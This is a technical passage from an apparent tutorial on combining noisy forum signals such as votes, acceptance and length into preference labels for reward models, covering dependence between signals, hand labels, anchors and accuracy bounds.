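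But the label model would be overconfident. When all three signals agree, it assigns a probability of 86%, which is correct for effort, but with $c$ at 0.5, the probability that the favored answer is better is only 68%.

The errors would also be systematic, occurring on pairs where a short, easy answer is better than a laborious one, and a reward model could learn that pattern from the text. The proxy may then fail when a developer uses it to train an assistant. A long worked example takes a human author time, so it is some evidence of care. But a language model can produce one easily, and a reward model that gives higher scores to signs of effort would reward it for doing so whether or not the example helps.

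In a model with several hidden variables, we still have to determine which one is quality. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines scores from several language models acting as judges, and separates the quality of a response from other influences the judges share, such as a bias toward long responses. By default, the method treats the variable that accounts for the most shared variation as quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where that rule may fail. The default is risky for forum metadata, where exposure could easily affect the signals more than quality does.

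### Whose preference is latent

Pepe and Janes object that the estimates in their field describe how well a test detects a disease that nobody has clinically defined. "The better answer" also needs a definition, because the accuracy of each signal depends on it. If the latent preference were the asker's verdict when she clicked, acceptance would be almost 100% accurate, because the click records that verdict. An accuracy of 65% makes sense only if the preference is defined some other way.

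One candidate is the community's preference. Stoddard defines quality this way, so the 69% to 80% range derived from his results describes how well votes match the community's taste. An expert could disagree with that taste. A security engineer, for example, would reject the answer that turns off certificate checks, however many votes it has. A paid annotator applies another standard. She reads both answers side by side but probably doesn't run either, so she may prefer the one with the clearer explanation.

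The choice of signals influences whose preferences the label model recovers. If a developer uses votes, bookmarks and shares, which all come from readers, the three signals will probably have the readers' taste in common. Acceptance would then look inaccurate wherever askers and readers want different things, even if the askers are right about their own problems.

Disagreement counts as error only after someone has decided whose preference is true. In their example of practical help and sympathy, Pan and colleagues treat a preference for the practical response as true and a preference for sympathy as noise. Someone building an assistant for people in distress might reasonably decide the opposite, and the same records would then have different error rates.

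For a coding assistant, a sensible target might be the asker's opinion after she has used the answer for a month. For questions about server security, an expert's judgment is safer. Votes, acceptance, length and recency don't directly record either.

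## When signals share a cause

Votes and acceptance both depend on exposure. If the worse of two answers was nearer the top of the page, both signals tend to favor it, and the triplet method treats this extra agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### The running example with exposure

Suppose that the better answer had more exposure in half of all pairs and the worse answer had more in the other half, with these accuracies:

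| Signal | Better answer more exposed | Worse answer more exposed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Acceptance | 77.5% | 52.5% | 65% |
| Length | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The averages match the running example, and within each half the signals err independently. But votes and acceptance are both at their best on the same pairs, which raises their agreement moment by 0.10, from 0.12 to 0.22. Their moments with length stay at 0.064 and 0.048. The triplet formula then gives

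$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{0.22 \times 0.064}{0.048}} \approx 0.54 \qquad |a_2| = \sqrt{\frac{0.22 \times 0.048}{0.064}} \approx 0.41 \qquad |a_3| = \sqrt{\frac{0.064 \times 0.048}{0.22}} \approx 0.12$$

or accuracies of 77%, 70% and 56% instead of 70%, 65% and 58%. The method overrates the two signals that err together and underrates length, which errs independently. Length loses because the inflated moment is in the denominator of its formula. If votes and acceptance were really that accurate, a 58% accurate length signal would agree with them more often than it does.

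Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case with ten labeling functions. Five always agree with each other and are right half the time, while the other five are 99% accurate and err independently. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five identical functions are 100% accurate and the five good ones are 50% accurate.

Exposure can also distort the estimate for recency. Suppose recency is no better than a coin toss, but the newer answer had less exposure in 75% of pairs. Recency's moment with votes is then −0.20. Dividing this by the estimated signed accuracy of votes, 0.54, gives −0.37 for recency, an accuracy of 32%. The label model would treat recency as evidence for the older answer and give it almost as much weight as acceptance, so exposure would influence the label through three signals.

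Even without recency, the biased estimates make the combined labels overconfident:

| Outputs | Share of pairs | Label model's probability that votes are right | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 33% | 91% | 84% |
| Length differs from the other two | 28% | 86% | 73% |
| Acceptance differs from the other two | 20% | 64% | 64% |
| Votes differ from the other two | 19% | 53% | 48% |

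The overconfidence affects the 61% of pairs on which votes and acceptance agree. In the last row, the label model's output also matches the votes, even though the other two signals are slightly more likely to be right.

### Accuracy that varies between threads

Two signals can agree too often even if exposure never favors the worse answer. Suppose votes and acceptance have signed accuracies of 0.6 and 0.5 in busy threads and 0.2 and 0.1 in quiet ones, with half the pairs in each. The averages are again 0.4 and 0.3, but the agreement moment is

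$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 \times 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 \times 0.1) = 0.16$$

instead of 0.12. If length is 58% accurate in both kinds of thread, the triplet method reports 73% for votes, 67% for acceptance and 57% for length.

In general, the moment equals the product of the average signed accuracies, plus their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. In the exposure example, the covariance is 0.10. It would be negative if acceptance were *less* accurate in busy threads, perhaps because the asker stops reading after the first few answers, and the moment would fall to 0.08. The method would then estimate the accuracy of votes at 66% and acceptance at 62%, which are too low, and length at 60%, which is too high.

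### How much dependence is harmless

*Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (Vasudevan, 2025) describes a job-search system at LinkedIn whose label model assumes that ten labeling functions err independently. Vasudevan argues that minor violations of this assumption do little harm to the final ranking model, because the system treats the labels as noisy anyway, but the paper doesn't report an experiment that tests this claim. The system calculates each function's accuracy from 4,500 search results that an in-house team labeled by hand, not from agreement between functions, so functions that err together can't inflate each other's estimated accuracy.

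Chen and colleagues show that unmodeled dependence biases accuracies estimated from agreement and makes a label model's combined labels wrong even if the accuracies are correct. Hand labels fix only the first problem. In the running example, a label model with the correct accuracies of 70%, 65% and 58% would give a probability of 86% when all three signals agree and 76% when length disagrees with the other two. The correct values are 84% and 73%. Those errors are small, so Vasudevan's claim is plausible for LinkedIn's system. If the accuracies are instead estimated from agreement, the model gives 91% and 86%.

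Whether a violation is minor depends on the strength of the signals. An excess of $\varepsilon$ in the moment of votes and acceptance multiplies both of their signed accuracies by

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{a_1 a_2}}$$

With an excess of 0.02, the method would estimate accuracy at 72% for votes and 66% for acceptance, which is probably good enough. For two signals that are each 55% accurate, the same excess would raise both estimates to 59%, nearly doubling their apparent advantage over chance.

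The excess of 0.10 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.11 between the errors of votes and acceptance. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges on preference pairs. If the errors of votes and acceptance were that strongly correlated, votes would appear to be 82% accurate.

More unlabeled data doesn't reduce this bias. With 100 million pairs, the estimate for votes in the running example would still be 77%, an error of 7 percentage points. An estimate from a random sample of about 42 hand-labeled pairs has a standard error of the same size. Chen and colleagues also give an upper bound on the lasting error, which grows with the number of unmodeled dependencies divided by the number of sources. One dependency among four metadata signals can therefore cause a much larger error than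 one among a hundred labeling functions.

### A test with four signals

We can't detect a shared cause from votes, acceptance and length alone, because independent signals with accuracies of 77%, 70% and 56% would produce exactly the same pattern of outputs.

A fourth signal adds three more moments but only one more unknown accuracy, so the data can contradict the assumption of independence. Suppose the developer asks a language model to judge each pair, and this judge is 75% accurate. The three products that should be equal are then:

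| Product | All independent | Exposure links votes and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Votes–acceptance × length–judge ($m_{12}\,m_{34}$) | 0.0096 | 0.0176 |
| Votes–length × acceptance–judge ($m_{13}\,m_{24}$) | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |
| Votes–judge × acceptance–length ($m_{14}\,m_{23}$) | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |

With about 9,000 independent pairs that have all four labels, the gap between the first two products would be three standard errors from zero. If 20% of pairs have an acceptance label, collecting that many requires about 45,000 pairs in total. If the fourth signal were only 52% accurate, the same test would need more than a million fully labeled pairs.

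A failed test doesn't identify the pair of signals responsible. The first product is too large if votes and acceptance agree too often, but also if length and the judge do. The second explanation is realistic too: *JABER* (2026) lists response length among the influences that can consistently affect language-model judges. These two situations produce the same share of every pattern of outputs, so no amount of data can distinguish them:

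| | Exposure links votes and acceptance | A taste for long answers links length and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 70% | 77% |
| Acceptance | 65% | 70% |
| Length | 58% | 56% |
| Judge | 75% | 68% |
| Excess agreement moment | 0.10 | 0.036 |

The developer has to choose between them using knowledge of how the site and the judge work.

A signal that tracks exposure can help with the test even if it carries no information about preference. If recency replaces the judge and, as before, the newer answer had less exposure in 75% of pairs, the three products are 0, −0.0080 and −0.0096. Because these are unequal, the signals fail the test, as they should.

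Passing the test doesn't show that the accuracies are right either. With the previous section's mix of easy and close pairs, all three products are still equal if the judge is always right on easy pairs and right half the time on close ones. The developer can detect this mixture by counting three-to-one splits among the signals, which are rarer than they would be if the signals were independent and had constant accuracies. But if all four signals measure authors' effort, with independent errors, even that count will look normal.

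### Learning the links from the data

With many labeling functions, a program can search for dependencies among them. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) models each function's output given all the others, averaging over the two possible true labels. The method penalizes every possible link between functions, which shrinks weak links to zero, and keeps those whose strength exceeds a threshold. For 100 functions this took 15 seconds, while estimating every possible correlation took over 40 minutes. On real tasks, using the learned links raised F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms, by an average of 1.5 points.

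Bach and colleagues prove that the method finds the right links with high probability if the model can describe the data correctly, every real link has some minimum strength, and each function's output helps estimate the links. The number of examples their guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of that minimum strength, so halving the minimum quadruples the number required.

*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) splits the inverse covariance matrix, which an earlier method used to estimate accuracies, into two parts. One part reflects the hidden label. The nonzero off-diagonal entries of the other part are the links between functions, and there are few of them if most functions are independent given the label. The method uses optimization to look for such a split.

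The split may not be unique with only a few sources. In the easiest case, where each source has at most one link and all the accuracies and correlations are equal, Varma and colleagues guarantee a unique split with 41 or more sources. With the unequal accuracies of votes, acceptance and length, the requirement would be at least 256. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method also helped on smaller problems:

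| Task | Sources | F1 assuming independence | F1 with learned links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone tumors in X-rays | 17 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 33 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| Action or romance films | 5 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| People in photographs | 3 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

In the X-ray task, the program found two groups of three rules. The rules in one group all relied on the sharpness of the tumor's edge, and those in the other all relied on its shape. The photograph task is a less useful guide for votes, acceptance and length, because three signals on randomly ordered pairs contain no evidence of a link between them.

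Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, found that modeling too many dependencies can do more harm than ignoring them all. They wrote 135 word-based rules for classifying film reviews and used 85 rules for telling professors' biographies from teachers'. They used the true labels to rank possible dependencies by strength, and added them to the label model from the strongest down. On film reviews, the first 5 to 15 dependencies improved the final classifier very slightly. Adding more lowered its score by up to 4 points on one task and 8 on the other, on a 100-point scale where 50 is chance. Every dependency was sensible, such as one between "worth" and "not worth". Dependencies learned with Bach and colleagues' method also gave worse results than assuming independence.

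Rühling Cachay and colleagues suggest that their rules were already close to independent, and that more complex models need more data. They recommend comparing label models on a small hand-labeled set. Ratner and colleagues observed similar overfitting in Snorkel on the chemical task, where performance first improved and then worsened as they lowered the threshold for including a link. They recommend stopping just before the number of links begins to rise steeply.

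These results are a reason not to let a program choose freely among the six possible links between four weak signals. The search methods work best when few pairs are linked, and exposure alone could link three of the six by affecting votes, acceptance and recency. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a related problem in language-model judges, whose dense correlations it attributes to shared training data, architectures and prompts. The results are not evidence against modeling one link between votes and acceptance, which the developer has good reason to expect from how the site works.

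Chen and colleagues use a simpler correction that doesn't require finding the links. They take the median over all triplets, so a minority of bad ones has little effect. On film reviews, this raised F1 from 64.8 to 68.1, compared with 71.8 when they calculated the accuracies from true labels. Their guarantee requires more than five sources. With only votes, acceptance, length and the judge, votes belong to three triplets. The two that include acceptance both give the wrong accuracy, 77%, so the median is wrong too. With six signals, only four of the ten triplets for votes would include acceptance, and the median would be correct.

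The label model could instead include exposure as a second hidden variable. As the previous section showed, four two-valued signals are too few to fit such a model without further restrictions. Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 language-model judges, and their results still depended heavily on which version of their method they used. On the Stanford preferences from Reddit, one version matched the vote-based labels 69.5% of the time and another 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

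### Modeling a known link, merging or dropping

If the developer knows that votes and acceptance share a cause, she can avoid triplets that contain both. Fu and colleagues' method lets the user list such links and chooses triplets accordingly. With the judge as a fourth signal, the triplet of votes, length and judge gives estimated accuracies of 70%, 58% and 75%, respectively. Replacing votes with acceptance gives an accuracy of 65% for acceptance. The product of the signed accuracies of votes and acceptance is 0.12, but their observed moment is 0.22. The shared cause accounts for the remaining 0.10.

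The label model can then treat the two signals jointly. Both are right on 48% of pairs and both are wrong on 13%, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the separate odds from the biased estimates would have given about 8 to 1.

This method needs the fourth signal because three signals give only three moments, too few to determine three accuracies and the size of the excess. The judge must also be independent of length. If the judge favors long answers, the triplets that avoid the votes–acceptance link still contain a link between length and the judge.

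Another option is to merge votes and acceptance into a single function that outputs a label when they agree and abstains otherwise. They agree on 61% of the pairs that both label, and the shared label is right 79% of the time. On the other 39%, votes are right only 56% of the time, so abstaining loses little information. The merged function needs two other informative signals to form a triplet, and it also abstains when either votes or acceptance does. Acceptance covers few pairs in long threads, so a developer could keep a separate vote function for the pairs it doesn't cover.

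Dropping acceptance is the simplest remedy. Votes, length and the judge then form a valid triplet, but the developer loses the only signal that records the asker's choice. Without the judge, dropping acceptance leaves just two signals, which are too few to identify their accuracies.

### Dividing the data by traffic and time

A developer can also group the pairs so that the shared cause varies less within each group. In the example with busy and quiet threads, the triplet method gives the correct accuracies in each group, and averaging across the groups recovers the overall accuracies of 70% and 65%.

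The quiet threads need much more data because their signals are weaker. The moment of acceptance and length is only 0.016 there, so a standard error of 10% requires about 390,000 pairs, compared with 43,000 in the original example. Page views are a better measure of traffic here than votes, because grouping pairs by vote totals would select them partly on the outcome that the vote function uses, which could create new dependencies.

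Exposure is harder to control for. The developer can't sort pairs by whether the better answer had more exposure, because she doesn't know which answer is better. But she can group pairs by the time between their two answers, since answers posted close together should have had similar exposure. Suppose that for answers posted within an hour of each other, accuracy varies with exposure only from 65% to 75% for votes and from 62.5% to 67.5% for acceptance. The excess moment then falls to 0.005, and the method's estimates are 70.4% for votes and 65.3% for acceptance.

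The estimated accuracy of length can help show whether exposure inflates the agreement between votes and acceptance. If it does, the estimates for votes and acceptance will rise with the time gap while the estimate for length falls. A real improvement in votes and acceptance wouldn't lower the estimate for length. But that estimate could also fall because length becomes less informative, for example if late answers are often short corrections.

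Answers posted close together don't necessarily get equal exposure. Stack Exchange sorts answers by votes by default, so an answer posted ten minutes earlier can gain the first vote and keep the higher position for months. Even if the estimates are correct for answers posted close together, they may not apply to pairs posted months apart, where exposure differs most.

### Signals from separate sources

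Voters and askers see the same page, so a better additional signal would come from someone who hasn't seen it. Language-model judges meet this condition if the developer shows them only the text, but several judges may add less evidence than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues summarize the loss with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Their ten judges had a correlation of 0.206, so together they measured the average error rate only as precisely as about 3.5 independent judges would.

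Hossain and colleagues found that judge models from different companies still made correlated errors. On 400 pairs from a standard benchmark, GPT, Claude and Grok judges were 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across all six leading models tested, judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was 0.07. The study doesn't identify the cause, but its results suggest that whether judges come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent.

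For the Git question, a developer could run each answer's commands on a test copy of a project and record whether they undo the commit without losing work. The result wouldn't depend on the answer's page position, earlier votes or extra explanation. The test would only cover questions whose answers a program can run, and it would measure whether an answer works, not how clearly it explains the solution. On those questions, the test could replace the language-model judge as the third signal alongside votes and length.

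## Adding hand labels, anchors and bounds

For questions whose answers a program can't test, too few of the metadata signals are informative, and some of them tend to be wrong on the same answers, so their outputs alone may not be enough to determine how accurate each signal is. A developer then needs other information, which she can get by paying for hand labels, finding a signal whose reliability she already knows or, if she runs the site, randomizing what readers see. Without any of these, she can still calculate the range of accuracies consistent with the data.

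### How precisely hand labels measure accuracy

If annotators label a random sample of $n$ pairs, the share $p$ on which votes match their labels estimates the accuracy of votes directly, whatever the other signals do. (This treats the annotators' verdicts as the truth, which they only approximate.) The 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the running example, with prices at Lambert's one to ten dollars per pair, this gives:

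| Labeled pairs | Votes | Acceptance | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64–76% | 58–72% | 51–65% | $200–$2,000 |
| 1,000 | 67–73% | 62–68% | 55–61% | $1,000–$10,000 |
| 5,000 | 69–71% | 64–66% | 57–59% | $5,000–$50,000 |

With 200 labels, preferences inferred from length are only just distinguishable from a coin toss. Vasudevan's rule of thumb is that keeping the error to at most $E$ requires about $1/E^2$ labels, so a limit of 5 percentage points requires 400 labels and a limit of 2 points requires 2,500.

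The table counts only pairs on which the function outputs a label. If acceptance covers 20% of pairs, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 200 that can be used to evaluate acceptance. The developer can avoid this waste by sampling separately from the pairs that acceptance covers. She should also take only one pair per thread, since pairs from the same thread aren't independent.

### When a few hundred labels beat a million unlabeled pairs

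In the running example, one labeled pair is worth about 31 unlabeled pairs for estimating the accuracy of votes. This ratio depends on the other signals. If the third signal were 51% accurate instead of 58%, it would be about 1,800, and 600 labeled pairs would give as precise an estimate as 1.1 million unlabeled ones.

When signals err together, more unlabeled data doesn't help. In the exposure example, the estimate for votes stays at 77%, while 200 labels estimate the true 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points. Chen and colleagues calculate that the relative value of a label then grows in proportion to the number of unmodeled dependencies and to the amount of unlabeled data. They also combined the estimates from labeled and unlabeled data, which in some cases did better than either alone. In the exposure example, even the best weighting, which requires knowing the bias, would reduce the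 typical error only from 3.2 points to 2.9.

The first hand labels are better used to check the label model. With 1,000 of them, the gap between 77% and 70% is nearly five standard errors, so the developer would almost certainly notice it.

With the same 1,000 labels, she can combine the signals without the independence assumption. Three functions that never abstain produce only four patterns of agreement. She can count how often votes are right in each pattern, with standard errors of 2 to 4 points, and use those rates as the probabilities for the whole dataset. This works only because there are so few signals, since ten functions would produce 512 patterns, with about two labels for each.

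LinkedIn's job search used a small hand-labeled set to help adjust the labels on hundreds of millions of training examples. Vasudevan used part of the 4,500 hand-labeled results to weight ten labeling functions, and tested the combined label on the rest. Given one extremely irrelevant job and one other, the combined label ranked them correctly 86% of the time. In live use, the search retrained on the adjusted labels raised job sessions by 0.8% and positive ratings from recruiters by 11%. Vasudevan doesn't compare these weights with weights estimated from agreement, so the results support the whole system more than the hand labels in particular.

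Hand labels can also improve the labeling functions themselves. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds conditions to a function where it contradicts the labels. On a forum, such a program might make the acceptance function abstain on answers posted after the asker had accepted one.

### CleanRM: an error rate for each response

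Pan and colleagues' CleanRM uses a few clean labels to estimate separate error rates for each response, rather than one overall accuracy. It works with feedback on single responses, such as a like or its absence. For each prompt and response $x$, a neural network estimates $\mu(x)$, the chance that a good response gets recorded as bad, and $\nu(x)$, the chance that a bad one gets recorded as good.

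With these rates, the method converts each recorded label $r$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) into a corrected value:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu(x)}{1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)}$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\nu$ is 0.1. A recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. Neither is a sensible label on its own, but their averages are correct. A good response gets a recorded 1 in 80% of cases, so its average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1. For a bad response the average is 0.

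Pan and colleagues train the network by comparing the corrected values with the clean labels using optimal transport, which matches one collection of examples to another with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between a noisy example and a clean one is larger if their texts differ or if the corrected value differs from the clean label. Training adjusts the network's estimated error rates to reduce the total mismatch. For example, if noisy responses that resemble a clean, good response have low corrected values, training can raise $\mu$ for them. They then train a reward model on all the noisy data, with a penalty that uses the estimated rates to cancel the errors on average.

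Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets of rated responses. They converted the ratings to good or bad, kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied from response to response. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative score means the model predicts those labels worse than always guessing their average would.

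| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training directly on noisy labels | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Best earlier method without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best earlier method with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating separate rates accounts for much of the gain. The clean labels may matter less, because the best earlier method without them nearly matched the best one with them. On each dataset, several methods had a smaller average absolute error than CleanRM. But the improvement carried over to training an assistant. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, a model trained with CleanRM's rewards scored 0.79, compared with 0.67 for direct training on the noisy labels.

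None of the baselines trains on the clean 5% alone, which would be the simplest alternative and a strong one. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned directly on a few good labels performed about as well as weakly supervised ones.

Forum metadata would be a harder test than the simulated errors, which Pan and colleagues made depend on a reward model's prediction from the text. An answer's text contains little information about its position on the page, so the network could learn at best an average error rate over answers with high and low exposure. The method is also guaranteed to find the right rates only if responses with nearly identical text include both good and bad ones, which is unlikely for clear-cut cases. It doesn't yet handle pairs, which Pan and colleagues leave to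 future work.

### One trusted signal as an anchor

A website may already record something close to a hand label, which can serve as an anchor. An anchor is a signal whose relation to the latent preference the developer knows or is willing to assume, and she uses it to calibrate the other signals. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed the idea for Twitter, where they wanted to know whether users valued the tweets in their notifications. Clicking on a notification, replying, retweeting and marking a tweet as a favorite are each weak evidence of value. Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

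Their method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- **It responds to value.** Whatever else the user did, she is more likely to press the button in one case (she values the tweet, or she doesn't) than in the other.
- **It comes last.** Pressing the button doesn't influence any of the other actions.
- **It is equally trustworthy in every context.** Once a user has pressed it, the actions that led up to it say nothing more about whether she valued the tweet.

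The core of the proof is a pair of equations for each combination of actions. Take all notifications on which users clicked and then watched a video. Let $g$ be the number they valued and $h$ the number they didn't, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances of pressing the button in the two cases. Then

$$\text{pressed} = \alpha g + \beta h \qquad \text{not pressed} = (1-\alpha)\, g + (1-\beta)\, h$$

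The left-hand sides are observable. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are known and differ, the equations have exactly one solution. Suppose there are 1,000 such notifications and users pressed the button on 60 of them. $\alpha$ is 0 by assumption. If $\beta$ is 20%, then $h$ is 300 and $g$ is 700, so watching the video after a click implies a 70% chance that the user valued the tweet.

The result is sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 10%, the chance falls to 40%. If it is 5%, $h$ would have to be 1,200 and $g$ −200, which is impossible, so an assumption is wrong.

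The anchor alone isn't enough to estimate $\beta$. Milli and colleagues estimated it using older data, in which Twitter had sent some notifications at random and chosen others by algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this step a heuristic, and the answer depends on it as much as on the anchor.

They fitted three versions of the model to three days of notifications. One treats all actions as independent given value. Another adds the required steps, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. The full model also allows for users who click or open a notification before deciding to press "See less often". These are the estimated probabilities that a user valued the tweet, given each action:

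| Action | All independent | Required steps | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marked as favorite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Turned off notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |

Assuming independence gave negative probabilities for 8 of the 13 actions. After one realistic link was added, between looking at a tweet and rejecting it, a click became evidence that the user valued the tweet, where before it had been evidence against that. Even with a good anchor, a developer therefore still needs to model how the other signals depend on each other. Milli and colleagues added the link after the simpler model gave implausible results, so the full model's plausible results are weak evidence for it. They suggest surveying users as a further check, but don't report a survey.

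### Anchors on a question-and-answer site

For pairs in random order, an anchor of known accuracy is enough to estimate the accuracy of votes without a third signal. If the anchor is 95% accurate, its signed accuracy is 0.90. If its errors are independent of the votes' errors and the two agree on 68% of pairs, their agreement moment is 0.36. The signed accuracy of votes is then 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40, which is an accuracy of 70%. About 1,280 records with both signals would be as informative as 1,000 hand labels.

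Acceptance is the obvious candidate, but the developer is still trying to find out how reliable it is. If she assumed it was 90% accurate when it was really 65%, she would conclude that votes are 57.5% accurate instead of 70%. Twitter's favorites have the same weakness. According to Milli and colleagues, people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Similarly, some askers presumably accept an answer just to close the thread. When Stack Overflow pinned accepted answers to the top of the page, acceptance also influenced later votes, so it didn't come last.

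A *moved* acceptance mark would be stronger evidence. If the asker first accepts B and later switches to C, she has seen both and changed her mind. Where a site records such switches, they could anchor the votes. But an asker may switch because she notices that C has far more votes, so a switch is less trustworthy when votes favor C. Switches also tend to favor newer answers, so they would make recency look better than it is. And they happen only on some questions, where votes may be more or less accurate than elsewhere.

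The developer could also use moderators' decisions to remove answers as wrong or dangerous. A removal is strong evidence against an answer, but it also stops the answer from collecting votes, so the developer would have to use only the votes from before the removal. Most pairs also contain no answer that a moderator would remove.

### Randomizing the order on the page

A site's owner can create a signal that exposure doesn't distort. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims devised a way to do this for search results, where position strongly affects clicks. They describe an experiment that reversed Google's top two results. Even when judges considered the lower one more relevant, users clicked the upper one in 12 of 36 cases and the lower one in 9.

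The FairPairs algorithm pairs neighboring results and swaps each pair with a probability of one half. To vary which results share a pair, it starts pairing at random from either the first or the second result. No result moves by more than one place, so the effect on users is small. When a user clicks on the lower result of a pair, the algorithm counts the click as a vote for that result over the one above. Eye-tracking studies suggest that people read from the top down, so the user has probably seen the upper result by then.

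Each answer's votes are counted only from users who saw it directly below the other answer, so position affects both counts equally. In the earlier invented example, 20% of voters pick whatever is on top, 10% guess, and 60% of the rest prefer B. Answer B gets 47% of the votes when it is below A, while A gets 33% when it is below B. The comparison correctly favors B, although A won the ordinary count whenever it was on top.

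Radlinski and Joachims prove that the comparison favors the more relevant result under two conditions. First, clicks must depend on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are, so the condition fails if users skip pages they already know. Second, making a result more relevant must increase clicks on it by more than it increases clicks on the result below.

On a forum, the owner would also have to hide the scores from these readers, since Muchnik and colleagues showed that one early vote can sway later voters. Telling 47% from 33% with confidence takes more than 200 votes in each order, which few answers will get. But the owner doesn't need to settle each pair. In the example, a single vote cast under random order favors B 57% of the time, so it can serve as a weak labeling function whose errors don't depend on exposure. With acceptance at 65%, measuring the agreement moment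 between the vote and acceptance with a standard error of 10% would take about 57,000 pairs. Outside researchers can't do this with old data, because vote totals don't record the order each voter saw.

### The accuracies that remain possible

*Partial identification* means reporting every value that fits the data instead of adding assumptions until only one is left. Without assuming independence, the agreement rates in the running example are consistent with any vote accuracy from 0% to 100%. Hand labels narrow the range for other signals too. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error rates of two functions differ by at most the share of examples on which they disagree.

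Votes and acceptance disagree on 44% of pairs. If hand labels show that votes err on 30%, acceptance errs on at most 74% (30% + 44%). At least one of the two is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 44%, and acceptance errs on at least 14%. Its accuracy is therefore between 26% and 86%. Learning that length is 58% accurate wouldn't narrow this range.

Now suppose the developer knows all three accuracies exactly, 70%, 65% and 58%, but still doesn't assume independence. The probability that votes are right depends on the pattern of outputs:

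| Outputs | If errors are independent | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 86% | 66–100% |
| Length differs from the other two | 76% | 58–100% |
| Acceptance differs from the other two | 63% | 44–91% |
| Votes differ from the other two | 48% | 19–68% |

A simple majority vote could be right on 62% to 83% of pairs, so combining the signals might do worse than votes alone. But when the accuracies are known, any one of the four rows determines the other three. If the developer spends 200 hand labels on pairs where all three signals agree, she can estimate every row with a standard error of 3.5 points or less.

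Álvarez and colleagues automate this kind of calculation. For any group of examples, their method finds the highest and lowest average probability of a given label that are consistent with the functions' outputs and estimated error rates, within a margin for sampling error. If the range were 50% to 70% for examples that a label model scored above 90%, the model would be overconfident on those examples. The intervals hold for all groups at once, so the developer can search for problem groups without invalidating the result.

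Their experiments used 100 labeled examples to estimate the error rates. On a dataset of animal images with 36 labeling functions, the intervals contained the true proportions and narrowed as functions were added. Three weak signals provide much less information than 36 labeling functions. If the accuracies in the running example came from 100 labels each, allowing one standard error either way would lower the bottom of the range for unanimous pairs from 66% to 51%.

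Maia Polo and colleagues apply the same principle to the model trained on the labels. Suppose the label model is correct and gives the probabilities for independent errors, and a reward model agrees with the majority of the signals on 80% of the pairs in every pattern. The reward model could be right on 88% of pairs if it disagrees mostly where the majority is wrong, but on as few as 51% if it disagrees mostly where the majority is right. Its accuracy is fixed at a single figure, 63%, only if the text contains no evidence about the better answer beyond the signals, in which case there would be no reason to train a reward model on text.

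The bounds are narrow when the signals nearly determine the label, and they are only as accurate as the label model used to compute them. On a four-topic news dataset, Maia Polo and colleagues' method put a classifier's accuracy between 42% and 90%, and the actual figure was 76%. On two video tasks, where the bounds were much narrower, choosing among trained models by their bounds gave better results than choosing with 100 labeled examples. Votes, acceptance and length are closer to the signals in the news dataset. For the reward model above, 100 hand-labeled test pairs would cost $100 to $1,000 and give an interval about half as wide as the 51% to 88% range.

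## Correcting the training of the reward model

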